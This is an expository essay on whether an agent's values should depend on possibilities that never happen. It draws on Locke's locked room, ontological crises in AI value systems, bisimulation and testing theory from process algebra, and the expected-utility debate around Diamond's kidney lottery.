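# Whether an agent's values should depend on branches that never happen

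## The question and the terms it needs

Decision theory describes an agent by its beliefs and its values. Its beliefs form a model of which situations can arise and what leads to what. Its values form a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things might turn out. Most of these possibilities never happen, such as working at a job the agent turned down or a coin landing tails when it in fact landed heads. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether possibilities that never happened can still affect the value of what did. The disagreement matters in practice for any agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one, because the agent must restate its old values in new terms, and the restatement may keep or lose facts about what would have happened otherwise.

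### The locked room

In the chapter *Of Power* of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke imagined a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in. The man wakes, finds someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he has no power to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* splits Locke's liberty into two conditionals, both of which must hold for a person to be free with respect to an action: she can do it if she wills to do it, and she can refrain if she wills to refrain. The man can stay, as he wants to, but he could not leave if he wanted to, though he never wants to.

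Locke described only the locked room, but it can be compared with an unlocked one. In both cases, a resident chooses to stay in the room from seven until eleven and reads. In the first, the door is unlocked all evening. In the second, someone quietly bolts it from outside before seven and unbolts it after eleven. Nobody tries the door, and the resident never learns about the bolt, so the resident feels no different. The same events happen between seven and eleven in both cases.

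Now let two people who know all of this score the evenings.

| | Door unlocked, nobody tries it | Door locked, nobody tries it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace-only utility | 10 | 10 |
| Branch-dependent utility | 10 | 6 |

A trace-only utility function gives equal value to any two cases in which the same things happen, while a branch-dependent one can value them differently because different things *would* have happened. The exact numbers matter little. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) restates von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that a utility function is unique only up to multiplying it by a positive constant and adding another constant. The 6 and 10 could as well be 60 and 100. But no such rescaling can make equal scores unequal, and the dispute is about whether the scores should be equal.

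### World models, traces and branches

A *world model* is the set of states, events and transition rules in which an agent represents its world. Some authors call it an ontology. At each step in Levine's version, the world is in a *state* $z$ that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state. The model consists of a rule for which states produce which observations and a transition rule $T(z' \mid z, a)$, the probability of reaching state $z'$ after action $a$ in state $z$. In the example, the state includes where the resident is and whether the door is bolted. The observation is a shut door either way. The actions are to go on reading or to turn the handle.

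A *trace* is the sequence of events that the model records as having happened in one run: lamp lit, book read, lamp out. Levine's nearest term is "history", everything the agent has seen and done so far. A *branch* is a continuation that the model allows at some point, and an *unrealized branch* is one that did not happen. At nine o'clock in the unlocked room the resident could have turned the handle and walked into the hall. That branch appears nowhere in the trace, but it does appear in the transition rule, which needs an entry for every action in every state, including actions that nobody performs:

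$$T(\text{hall} \mid \text{room, unlocked, turn handle}) = 1$$
$$T(\text{hall} \mid \text{room, locked, turn handle}) = 0$$

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in every situation it might meet. "Read until eleven, but turn the handle if there is smoke" is a policy, and so is "read until eleven whatever happens". On an evening without smoke, both policies produce the same trace.

The trace here lists what the resident did and saw, and leaves out the bolt, although the bolt is also part of what happened. Besides histories, Levine's formalism has "trajectories", which include the hidden states. A trajectory that contained the bolt's position would differ between the two evenings, so a utility function on trajectories could return 10 and 6 without mentioning any branch. But this does not explain why the locked evening should get a 6. If the bolt were replaced with a chair wedged under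 the handle, or with a guard in the corridor who had orders to turn the resident back, the actual facts would change each time. Someone who gave the locked evening a 6 because the resident had no way out would presumably give these evenings a 6 too, since the same branch is closed in all of them.

### Three claims that sound alike

"What might have happened matters" can mean at least three things, and only one of them distinguishes 10 and 10 from 10 and 6.

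**Before choosing, an agent should weigh several possible futures.** Nobody disputes this. The usual way to do it is by *expected utility*: multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, and add up. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, write the expected utility of an option $f$ as

$$EU(f) = \sum_i u(f(S_i)) \cdot \Pr(S_i)$$

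where the $S_i$ are the ways the world might be, $f(S_i)$ is what the option leads to in each, and $u$ is the utility of that consequence.

Suppose the two scorers are planning the resident's evening at noon. The resident can stay in the room or go to a friend's house. Both scorers rate the friend's house at 9.5. There is a one-in-five chance that somebody will bolt the door of the room. The room is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 10 = 10$ under the trace-only function, so the resident stays in. It is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$ under the branch-dependent function, so the resident goes to the friend's house. Both scorers looked ahead and used the same formula, but they entered different values for staying in the bolted room. The second scorer can enter a 6 only by describing the consequence in enough detail to include whether the door would have opened.

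If the house might burn down, however, both planners at noon will want the door unlocked. The trace-only planner has as good a reason as the other, because the resident could still burn. Once the evening has ended without a fire, the trace-only scorer again gives scores of 10 and 10.

**The value of a finished history may depend on what did not happen.** Bradley and Stefánsson defend this view with the case of a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. One gets the kidney and the other dies. Most people, they suggest, find this less bad when they learn that the hospital drew lots, because the patient who died then had a chance. The opposing view, that the value of a case depends only on what actually happens, is called *ethical actualism*.

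Economics textbooks adopt the trace-only view, mostly without argument. In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) gave the example of consumer theory, in which a consumer picks the best bundle of goods they can afford. If every affordable bundle except that one is taken away, the standard theory counts the consumer as exactly as well off as before. The case is like the locked room, except that prices rather than a bolt rule out the alternatives. Sen asked whether economists were right to treat freedom as valuable only for what it helps people to get.

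He also distinguished how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom is worth. Given this distinction, a trace-only scorer can consistently agree with Locke that the bolted-in resident is not at liberty, and add that the resident lost nothing by it that evening.

**A decision rule can still give weight to branches that observation has ruled out.** Suppose a friend might have telephoned at eight with an invitation but did not. Under the usual rule, the resident drops that branch and chooses based on the possibilities that remain. Under *updateless choice*, the resident keeps to whichever policy was best by the probabilities held at the start, which include evenings when the friend calls. This rule is about how to choose, and it is compatible with either row of the table. One resident could choose updatelessly and still score the two evenings at 10 and 10, while another could drop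 ruled-out branches and score them at 10 and 6. An argument for updateless choice therefore does not, by itself, support the 6.

### What a change of world model forces into the open

An *ontological shift* is the replacement of one world model by another in which the old utility function may no longer be defined. The problem has been familiar in artificial intelligence since *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by how atoms move. If it is given a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function is undefined until someone translates it. *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) gives a more everyday example. A robot collects loose change around the house,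 using a world model made up of ordinary objects such as coins. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function needs a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so the robot's controlling program crashes when the new model supplies something else.

Some changes of mind about what exists are less severe than this. The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference entry, gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case. Wei Dai doubted that it was much of a crisis, since a world of people and matter without gods is the old world with the number of gods set to zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, similarly says that people can keep their values when their knowledge of the lowest level of description changes, because they do not define their values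 at that level. For example, someone who learns that doors are mostly empty space can still care whether a particular door opens.

In the locked room example, even a mild shift in the model causes trouble. Suppose the old model of the household contained no locks, and its utility function assigned 10 to a quiet evening in. The new model adds bolts, but no object has vanished and no program crashes. The old function does not settle what a quiet evening behind a bolt is worth. A function that assigns 10 to the evening with or without a bolt agrees with one that assigns 10 without a bolt and 6 with one on every case the old model could express. While every door opened, nobody had to decide whether the 10 was for the reading and the lamplight alone or for having them in a room that the resident could leave.

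The same decision arises in the other direction, when the new model has less detail than the old one. If the old model included locks and its utility function gave two states the values 10 and 6, but the new model tracks only where people are, then a single state, "in the room", replaces both. The translator can assign it 10, 6, or something in between, but every choice loses the distinction between the two states.

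The translator also can't assume that the new model keeps the lock just because it predicts as well as the old one. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, studied two agents who assign the same probabilities to a set of observations but explain them by different hidden variables. They proved that one agent can be sure its hidden variable is a function of the other's, whatever variables the other uses, only if its variable satisfies two conditions. The observations must be independent of one another once the variable's value is known, and each observation alone must be enough to work that value out. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, at least approximately, since every sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it. The bolt does not qualify on a quiet evening, because neither what the resident sees before nine nor what the resident sees afterwards reveals whether it is across.

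Designers of world models have to decide what a model's internal state should retain. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts these states by purpose, which determines what each one must keep. A state meant to show which futures are reachable has to include the bolt, but one used only to predict the view from a camera in the room can omit it, as long as nobody touches the door.

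One way to avoid this problem is to define utility on the agent's own inputs, which stay the same kind of thing whatever model the agent adopts. De Blanc rejected this because builders usually care about the world outside the agent, and the inputs are only a proxy for it. This definition also settles the present question without discussion, because the resident's inputs are the same on both evenings and the utility function must therefore score the evenings alike.

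### Identifying a state by its branches

A translation can also use unrealized branches without anyone valuing them. Suppose the old utility function awards 10 for an evening in the study, and the new model contains two rooms, labeled only A and B, with the same lamp and the same chair. The translator can find out which is the study by checking where somebody would end up after going through the door. From A they would enter the hall, as they would from the old study, and from B they would enter the garden. Nobody goes through the door that evening, so the translator has used an unrealized branch to identify A as the study. It can then award 10 for an evening in A whether or not the resident could have left. De Blanc's method for matching the states of two models relies on such branches, because it compares the models under every available action, taken or not.

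The reverse is also possible. Someone can tell which room is locked by looking at the bolt, without considering what would happen if anyone pushed the door, and then score the evening at 6 because the resident had no way out.

Keeping the two uses apart changes what an argument about translation can establish. If the new model has separate states for the locked and the unlocked room, a trace-only agent can give both a score of 10, and its only loss is the extra memory used. If the new model merges them, a branch-dependent agent permanently loses a distinction it cares about. An argument for separate states therefore doesn't show that their scores should differ. Even an agent that scores them equally has a reason to keep them separate, because the lock would matter if there were a fire tomorrow.

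## Which differences in unrealized branches can be observed

Some differences in what could have happened are easy to detect. For example, anyone can find out whether a door is locked by turning the handle. Other differences are harder to detect, and some would not show up in any test that an observer could reasonably run, though an agent might still have reason to care about them. Process theory, the part of computer science that studies how systems behave step by step, has exact results on which differences each kind of test can reveal.

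### Two rooms with the same traces

Suppose a resident comes downstairs into a room with two exits, one to the hall and one to the garden. Let $a$ stand for entering the room, $b$ for leaving by the hall and $c$ for leaving by the garden. In the *free room*, both exits stay open. In the *latching room*, a mechanism locks one exit as the resident comes in, and chance decides which. Process theorists write steps in sequence side by side and put a plus sign between alternatives:

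$$\text{free room: } a(b+c) \qquad\qquad \text{latching room: } ab+ac$$

Each expression describes a tree. In the free room, a single $a$ leads to a fork between $b$ and $c$. In the latching room, the fork comes first, so $a$ can happen in two ways, and each leaves only one exit open.

Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003), in *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced*, write $P \xrightarrow{a} P'$ when a system $P$ can take the step $a$ and carry on as $P'$. They define the traces of $P$ as the finite sequences of steps after which it can stop:

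$$tr(P) = \{\, s : P \xrightarrow{s} P' \text{ and } P' \text{ can take no further step} \,\}$$

Two systems $P$ and $Q$ are *trace equivalent* if $tr(P) = tr(Q)$. The two rooms are trace equivalent because both have the possible traces $ab$ and $ac$.

Two systems are trace equivalent if they allow exactly the same traces, which is a much stricter condition than having the same events happen on one evening. The locked and unlocked rooms described earlier had the same trace on a quiet evening, but they are not trace equivalent, because the resident could walk out at nine only in the unlocked room. The free room and the latching room are trace equivalent and differ only in their branching structure, that is, in when an option closes.

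This difference already matters to a planner with a trace-only utility function. Let $ab$ be worth 1 and $ac$ worth 0, so that the resident wants to reach the hall. In the free room the resident chooses the exit. In the latching room chance has chosen it, with even odds:

$$V(a(b+c)) = \max(1, 0) = 1 \qquad\qquad V(ab+ac) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The planner should therefore accept a loss of up to half a unit to have the free room. But once the resident has left by the hall, a trace-only function scores the evening 1 in either room. The planner needed the branching structure only to work out what the resident could control.

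The notation doesn't show who or what makes each choice. In van Glabbeek (1990), *The Linear Time*, a tree can fork without any account of how the choice is made. The free room would be worth $\tfrac{1}{2}$ too if a coin picked its exit, and the latching room would be worth 0 if a hostile host decided which exit to lock.

### Contexts and bisimulation

A programmer who wants to replace one component with another needs to know how each behaves inside a larger program, not only its traces on its own. A *context*, written $C[X]$, is a program with a gap in it, and $C[P]$ is that program with $P$ in the gap. One simple context blocks the step $c$, as if somebody had barred the garden exit from outside. In this context, the free room's only trace is $ab$, while the latching room has the traces $ab$ and $a$, because the resident sometimes comes in, finds the hall exit locked, and is stuck.

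Two systems are *trace congruent* with respect to a language if they have the same traces in every context the language can express. A theory of when programs mean the same thing is *fully abstract* if it distinguishes two programs exactly when some context reveals a difference. The free room and the latching room are trace equivalent but not trace congruent, so a fully abstract theory must distinguish them.

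Two languages for describing interacting systems appeared around 1980, and they came with different standards of sameness. In CSP, designed by Tony Hoare, two systems count as different only if some context reveals it. Robin Milner's CCS uses *bisimulation*, which makes no mention of contexts. A relation $R$ between systems is a bisimulation if, whenever $P \mathrel{R} Q$ and for every step $a$:

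- if $P \xrightarrow{a} P'$, then there is a $Q'$ with $Q \xrightarrow{a} Q'$ and $P' \mathrel{R} Q'$
- if $Q \xrightarrow{a} Q'$, then there is a $P'$ with $P \xrightarrow{a} P'$ and $P' \mathrel{R} Q'$

Two systems are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

Bisimulation can also be defined as a game. In each round, a challenger takes a step in either system, and a defender must answer with the same step in the other. The challenger wins if the defender has no answer. For the two rooms, the challenger enters the latching room in the way that leaves only the hall exit open, and the defender can only answer by entering the free room. The challenger then switches to the free room and leaves by the garden. The defender cannot match this step, so the rooms are not bisimilar. Bisimulation does ignore some differences between trees, however. For example, the system $a+a$ has two ways of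 doing the same thing and is bisimilar to $a$.

In *Branching Time and Abstraction in Bisimulation Semantics* (1989), van Glabbeek and Weijland describe bisimulation in another way, by colouring the nodes of the trees. Two nodes may share a colour only if the same coloured traces start from both, where a coloured trace lists the colours along the way as well as the steps. They proved that two systems are bisimilar exactly if some colouring of this kind gives them the same coloured traces. A node's colour represents what could still happen from there, which is what bisimulation adds to a trace. After $a$, the free room has the colour for "hall or garden", while the latching room has either the colour for "hall only" or the one for "garden only". A utility function that depends only on coloured traces can therefore be branch-dependent, because the colours contain information about unrealized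 branches.

### Three lotteries

Blocking one exit was enough to tell the rooms apart. Other pairs of systems are harder to separate. Suppose a lottery sells electronic scratch cards. A customer buys a ticket ($a$) and scratches it ($b$), and then it wins ($c$) or loses ($d$). Three lotteries could run on the same screens:

| Lottery | Tree | When the draw happens |
|---|---|---|
| Presorted | $abc+abd$ | At purchase |
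| Live | $a(bc+bd)$ | At scratching |
| Mixed | $a(bc+bd)+abc$ | At scratching, except that some tickets are certain winners from purchase |

All three systems have the traces $abc$ and $abd$. To show what an observer needs to tell such systems apart, van Glabbeek imagined each one as a machine in a sealed box. A display shows the current step, switches let the observer block steps, and when the machine pauses, lamps show which steps it is ready to take.

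None of this equipment can distinguish the presorted lottery from the live one. In both, only the scratching lamp is lit after a purchase. After scratching, only the winning or losing lamp is lit, and either result can occur in both lotteries. An observer can tell the lotteries apart with a duplicator, which copies the machine in its present state. If the observer copies an unscratched ticket and scratches both copies, the results can differ only in the live lottery. An undo button also works, because a losing ticket in the live lottery may win when it is scratched again.

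The duplicator does not separate the live lottery from the mixed one. If an observer scratches a hundred copies of a ticket and all of them win, the ticket could be a certain winner, but it could also be a live ticket that was lucky a hundred times. In the other direction, the mixed lottery also sells live tickets, so any pattern of results from the live lottery can occur in the mixed one too. The systems still differ, and Bloom and colleagues separate them with the formula

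$$\langle a \rangle [b] \langle c \rangle\, tt$$

Here $\langle a \rangle$ means "some $a$-step leads to a state where", $[b]$ means "every $b$-step leads to a state where", and $tt$ is always true. For the lottery, the formula means that a customer can buy a ticket that wins however the scratching goes, which is true of the mixed lottery and false of the live one. The formula belongs to a logic devised by Matthew Hennessy and Milner, who proved that two systems with finitely many options at each step are bisimilar exactly if they satisfy the same formulas. Claims about every step are difficult for an observer to confirm, since a list of wins does not rule out a loss.

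*Ready simulation* is the relation that fits what an observer with a duplicator can find out. A relation $S$ is a ready simulation if, whenever $P \mathrel{S} Q$ and for every step $a$:

- if $P \xrightarrow{a} P'$, then there is a $Q'$ with $Q \xrightarrow{a} Q'$ and $P' \mathrel{S} Q'$
- if $P$ cannot take the step $a$, then neither can $Q$

Two systems $P$ and $Q$ are *ready similar* if there is a ready simulation from $P$ to $Q$ and another from $Q$ to $P$. In the game, the challenger picks one system at the start and stays with it, and the defender must also always reach a state that offers the same steps as the challenger's.

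The live and mixed lotteries pass this test. If the challenger plays in the live lottery, the defender can copy every move, because the mixed lottery contains the whole live tree. If the challenger plays in the mixed lottery and buys a certain winner, the defender buys a live ticket. The challenger can then only scratch the certain winner and win, and the defender can match this because the live ticket also has a winning scratch. The defender loses only under the rules of bisimulation, which let the challenger switch lotteries during the game. The challenger buys the certain winner, then switches to the defender's live ticket and scratches it to a loss, which the defender cannot match with the certain winner.

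### What contexts can recover

Bloom and colleagues, who published a preliminary version of their work in 1988, asked what must be added to CCS so that contexts could reveal every failure of bisimilarity. A trivial answer is to add an operator that takes two systems and signals if they are not bisimilar. They rejected this answer because it assumes that bisimulation is important instead of showing why. A similar operator could justify any other distinction, including one between $a$ and $a+a$. No algorithm can always decide whether the operator should signal, and they knew of nobody who wanted it in a programming language.

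Bloom and colleagues therefore defined a broad class of reasonable languages, called GSOS. A GSOS rule specifies what a compound system can do next, based on which single steps its parts can and cannot take. The rule can also copy the parts. Nearly all the operations that researchers had proposed for such languages fit this format, and they showed that the obvious ways of loosening it cause problems. For example, if rules can depend both on what a part can do two steps ahead and on what a part cannot do, one can define an operation that can take a step if and only if it cannot.

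The main theorem of Bloom and colleagues is that two systems have the same traces in all GSOS contexts if and only if they are ready similar. The live lottery and the mixed one are ready similar, so a program in any GSOS language has the same traces whichever of the two it contains. Bloom and colleagues also added two operations to CCS, one for copying and one for controlled communication, and contexts in the resulting language can distinguish any two systems that are not ready similar. The theorem assumes finitely many options at each step, no hidden internal steps and an observer who sees only completed traces.

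They concluded that bisimulation is useful for proving programs correct but is a poor definition of correctness, because computational distinctions should rest on differences someone can see "at the terminal".

### Tests that do reach bisimulation

Observers with stronger powers can recover bisimulation. Milner supposed that the weather decides which of several possible $a$-steps a machine takes, and that the observer can choose among finitely many kinds of weather. A customer with this power could copy a ticket and scratch a copy in every kind of weather. If every copy won, the ticket would be a certain winner. Samson Abramsky described this power more abstractly as copying combined with *global testing*, which means running the copies through every possible operating environment. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou replaced control of the weather with repetition. If every possible step has some probability,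 an observer who repeats an experiment often enough can be as confident as they like of having seen everything that can happen.

Van Glabbeek agreed with Bloom and colleagues that global testing is unrealistic. He added that Milner's observer would learn which weather leads to which result, and Larsen and Skou's would learn how probable each result is, neither of which bisimulation captures.

When a model includes probabilities, Larsen and Skou count two states as bisimilar only if each step leads to matching states with equal probability. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues extended this work to systems with a continuum of states in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (2005). They proved that two states are bisimilar exactly if they pass every finite tree-shaped test with the same probability. A tree-shaped test is a trace with branch points, so the observer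 has to try several continuations from the same intermediate state.

The branch points are essential. Suppose a live ticket wins with probability $\tfrac{3}{4}$. In the mixed lottery, half the tickets are certain winners and the other half win with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which also comes to $\tfrac{3}{4}$. A customer who buys a million tickets from each lottery and scratches every ticket once will see about the same share of wins. Now let the customer copy each ticket before scratching it, and count how often both copies win:

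$$\text{live: } \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{9}{16} \qquad\qquad \text{mixed: } \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{10}{16}$$

With enough tickets, the customer can detect the difference between 9/16 and 10/16, but repetition distinguishes the lotteries only when combined with copying. *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Processes* (Cheung, Stoelinga and Vaandrager, 2007) proves this limit for an observer who can restart a machine and run statistical tests on the traces it displays, but has no duplicator. This observer can distinguish two systems only if they differ in the probability distributions over traces that they can produce.

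### Keeping branches that no test reveals

Van Glabbeek and Weijland conceded that observers need "extraordinary abilities" to detect everything that bisimulation distinguishes. They still recommended theories that keep the branching structure, because what an observer can detect depends on tools that can improve. Van Glabbeek wrote in *Verifications in branching bisimulation semantics are sound* that someone who has proved two systems equivalent based on what is observable today must redo the proof whenever a little more turns out to be observable. A proof that they have the same branching structure remains valid so long as no test can reveal more than that structure. He noted that more complex systems may have further internal structure, such as which events cause which.

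In *No coarser semantics (like weak bisimulation) has this property*, van Glabbeek granted that his testing scenario for this kind of equivalence might seem not very realistic. He replied that the purpose of the approach is to avoid having to decide which tests are realistic.

Bisimulation's extra precision need not make proofs much harder. Bloom, who argued against treating bisimulation as fundamental, verified a method for compiling programs into silicon chips and found the proof no harder up to bisimulation than up to trace congruence.

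The same reasoning applies to an agent's world model, even if the agent values only traces. Let a winning ticket be worth 1, and suppose the shop buys back unscratched tickets for 0.6. A customer who cannot tell tickets apart should scratch every ticket in either lottery, since each wins with probability 0.75. Then somebody invents a scanner that shows whether a ticket is a certain winner. In the live lottery it changes nothing. In the mixed lottery the customer can now scratch the certain winners and sell the rest, which is worth

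$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.6 = 0.8$$

A model that merged the two lotteries because no available test separated them could not represent what the scanner shows, so the customer could not work out what the scanner is worth. Process theorists keep the branches to protect their proofs, and the customer has a similar reason to keep them, which is to protect later plans. Later methods for carrying a utility function into a new world model use bisimulation for a related purpose, to match the states of the two models.

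Systems are harder to compare when they contain internal steps that nobody outside can see, written $\tau$, and more detailed models usually contain many of them. Milner's *observation equivalence* lets the defender take any number of $\tau$-steps before and after the visible step that answers a challenge. Van Glabbeek and Weijland pointed out that this ignores when options are ruled out. It treats $a(\tau b + c)$ and $a(\tau b + c) + ab$ as the same, although only in the second can $a$ itself rule out $c$. Their version, *branching bisimulation*, also requires the states just before and just after the visible step to match. They proved that the two equivalences agree whenever one of the systems has no hidden steps, as is often the case when an engineer compares a detailed implementation with a simple specification. Academia Europaea's *Robert Jan van Glabbeek* describes branching bisimulation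 as the standard used in most verification tools that check systems for equivalence.

### From "no test reveals it" to "it has no value"

The results about contexts suggest an argument against some branch-dependent utilities, which can be set out for the live and mixed lotteries:

1. No context reveals whether a lottery is live or mixed.
2. If no context reveals a difference, no agent can find out about it.
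3. If no agent can find out about a difference, it should not affect what anything is worth.

It would follow that nobody should value a ticket differently because it came from one lottery rather than the other.

The claim about contexts is a theorem if the contexts come from GSOS languages and the observer sees only traces, but it covers few of the cases people disagree about. Blocking an exit distinguishes the free room from the latching room, and copying distinguishes the presorted lottery from the live one. The bolt in the earlier example is even easier to detect, by turning the handle once. Someone who gives the locked evening a 6 is responding to a difference that a simple test would have revealed, even though nobody ran it.

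The step from contexts to agents is weaker, because the contexts in the theorem have powers that agents in the world usually lack. An agent who lives in the world it is testing usually has only one run, and cannot copy that world halfway through an evening, go back an hour or start again. A resident who enters the latching room once and finds the hall exit open has the same record as a resident of the free room. If an agent's values could not depend on anything its own record leaves open, that would rule out far more than the difference between the live and mixed lotteries. Some parts of the world can be copied or repeated. An engineer can save a program mid-run and start several copies from that point, and a shop may sell a million tickets similar enough to count as repetitions. But nobody can copy or repeat a whole life, or the only evening on which a particular guest visited.

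In another respect, agents can do more than contexts. A GSOS context can distinguish systems only by the steps they can and cannot take. Bloom and colleagues excluded rules that depend on how a program is written, because such rules can distinguish two programs that both do nothing. But a person can read the program. A customer who obtains the lottery's software can see that it marks some tickets as certain winners, and the programmer knew this before selling any tickets. Similarly, the resident could take the latch apart. So the theorem does not imply that nobody can know which lottery is which or act on a preference between them. Someone commissioning a lottery can order the live one. Inspection has limits too, and there are outcomes that no experiment reveals together, but those limits do not come from this theorem.

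Restricting value to observable differences also does not keep unrealized branches out of value altogether. A context reveals a difference between two systems if their traces would differ in it, even if nobody ever puts them there. The free room and the latching room count as observably different because of what would happen if somebody barred the garden exit. A person who lets value depend on any difference that some possible test would reveal may therefore value two evenings differently even though the same things happened on both and nobody ran a test. An ethical actualist, who holds that only what happens can affect value, needs a narrower rule.

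The remaining claim is that undetectable differences are worthless. Stoelinga and Vaandrager write in *A Testing Scenario for Probabilistic Automata* that the behaviour of an automaton is in the end "what an external observer perceives". This is a reasonable starting point for a theory of behaviour, as is Bloom and colleagues' requirement that differences show up at the terminal, but neither is a claim about value. Van Glabbeek makes the choice between the standards depend on the system's environment and its user's interests, and a user could be interested in when the draw happens.

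As a claim about value, the rule that only detectable differences matter excludes too much. A dying parent may hope that a child will be happy for another fifty years, although the parent will never find out. Someone else may hope that a friend keeps a secret even when nobody could trace the leak. These hopes are about what actually happens, so a trace-only utility function can include them as long as the trace contains the events. The rule would therefore exclude many trace-only values too. De Blanc objects to defining utility on an agent's inputs because the agent's builders usually care about the world outside it, and the same objection applies here.

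One could narrow the claim to say that a difference is worthless if it is undetectable *and* concerns only unrealized branches. The claim would then no longer cover the parent and the friend. But someone who accepts it needs a reason to treat unrealized branches differently from actual events that nobody detects, and the natural reason is that only actual events matter. If so, the bolted door doesn't matter either, though anybody could have detected it by turning the handle, so undetectability is irrelevant. People who reject that reason can care about differences that no test on tickets shows. Suppose, as in Bradley and Stefánsson's hospital, that a patient who lost a lottery for a kidney at least had a chance. If the hospital used electronic tickets, it could matter to the patient's family whether the draw was live or someone had handed over a ticket that was already certain to lose, even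 though both tickets would have lit the same lamps.

Undetectability does give such people a practical problem. A customer who pays extra for live tickets cannot tell by scratching them whether the shop supplied mixed ones with the same odds instead, so a dishonest shop could take the extra money every week. The customer has good reason to ask for an inspection of the software, or to stop paying extra if the shop refuses. Shoppers who pay more for coffee from farms with decent wages face the same risk, because they cannot tell from the coffee what the farms pay. The risk of fraud does not show that they were wrong to care about those wages.

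## Whether only what actually happens can matter

The ethical actualist scores both evenings at 10 because the unrealized branches never happened. This is a simpler reason to give those branches no value than the claim that nobody can detect them. Some economists and philosophers have used this idea to defend expected utility, while others have described cases in which it seems to give the wrong answer.

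### Samuelson's coin

The economist Paul Samuelson at first thought that expected utility was only a convenient approximation. *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (Cunningham, 2017) credits a 1950 letter from the statistician Leonard Savage with changing his mind. Savage argued that any sane person prefers action II to action I if II never has a worse consequence than I in the same event, and has a better one in at least one possible event.

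Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, defended a closely related axiom. Suppose a fair coin decides what a person gets. Option $A$ pays $A_1$ on heads and $A_2$ on tails, and option $B$ pays $B_1$ on heads and $B_2$ on tails. Writing $\succsim$ for "is at least as good as", the axiom is

$$\text{if } A_1 \succsim B_1 \text{ and } A_2 \succsim B_2, \text{ then } A \succsim B$$

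His reason was that the coin must land either heads or tails, but not both, so the comparison between the two heads prizes should not be "contaminated" by the tails prizes. Nobody ever receives the heads prize together with the tails prize, whereas a shopper's desire for milk can depend on whether there is tea at home, because the shopper will drink them together.

The philosopher John Broome cited Samuelson's remark with approval in 1991, and asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. The question is most persuasive if "affect" means "cause", since a prize that nobody received cannot cause anything. But value might depend on a fact without that fact causing anything. A doctor who calls a death preventable is describing what would have happened with treatment, and many families find a preventable death worse than an unavoidable one. An actualist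 can answer that these families are reacting to something that did happen, such as negligence. Testing actualism therefore requires cases that differ as little as possible except in the unrealized branch.

### The kidney lottery

The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known case of this kind in 1967, and it lies behind the hospital example described earlier. Bradley and Stefánsson call the two patients Ann and Bob. The hospital can give its one kidney to Ann outright, give it to Bob outright, or toss a fair coin. Someone with Diamond's preference ranks the toss above both outright gifts. If utility depends only on who gets the kidney, this requires

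$$u(\text{Ann}) < \tfrac{1}{2}u(\text{Ann}) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(\text{Bob})$$
$$u(\text{Bob}) < \tfrac{1}{2}u(\text{Ann}) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(\text{Bob})$$

No numbers satisfy both inequalities, because the average of two numbers cannot be larger than both of them. Mark Machina later gave an example with the same structure, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat.

Savage's event-by-event comparison also counts against the toss:

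| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Bob gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |
| Give it to Bob | Bob gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |

If the coin lands heads, the results are the same. If it lands tails, Ann gets the kidney instead of Bob, which is equally good because their claims are equal. The toss is not better in either case, so it seems nobody should prefer it.

Allowing for caution about risk does not accommodate Diamond's preference. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people may reasonably weight the worse results of a gamble more heavily than their probabilities suggest. But Diamond's preference requires a gamble to be worth more than every one of its prizes, and Bradley and Stefánsson point out that this is impossible even in Buchak's theory.

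Broome solved this by describing the outcomes differently. "Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Bob gets the kidney because the hospital picked him" can count as two outcomes, worth perhaps 10 and 6. The toss is then worth 10 whoever wins, while giving the kidney outright to either person is worth 6, so preferring the toss violates neither Savage's rule nor the expected utility formula.

Someone who can redescribe outcomes freely can never break an axiom. Suppose a diner chooses soup over salad, salad over pie, and pie over soup. These choices look inconsistent, but the diner could insist that soup chosen over salad is a different outcome from soup turned down for pie, and likewise for salad and pie, so that no outcome appears in two of the choices. To prevent this, Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer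 one to the other. The diner's outcomes presumably fail this test.

In the kidney case, however, Broome's test requires us to decide whether it is rational to care that Ann could have won before we can list the outcomes. The axioms allow the preference for the toss if it is and forbid it otherwise. Samuelson's axiom therefore cannot settle whether unrealized branches matter, because we have to answer that question before we can apply it.

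Redescription also creates a technical problem. Savage's theory assumes that one can construct a prospect by assigning any outcome to any event. But "Ann gets the kidney by a fair toss" cannot be assigned to both heads and tails, because Ann would then be certain to get it and the toss would not be fair. Broome acknowledged the problem. Bradley and Stefánsson add that anyone who labels an outcome "fair" must also explain what about the toss makes it fair.

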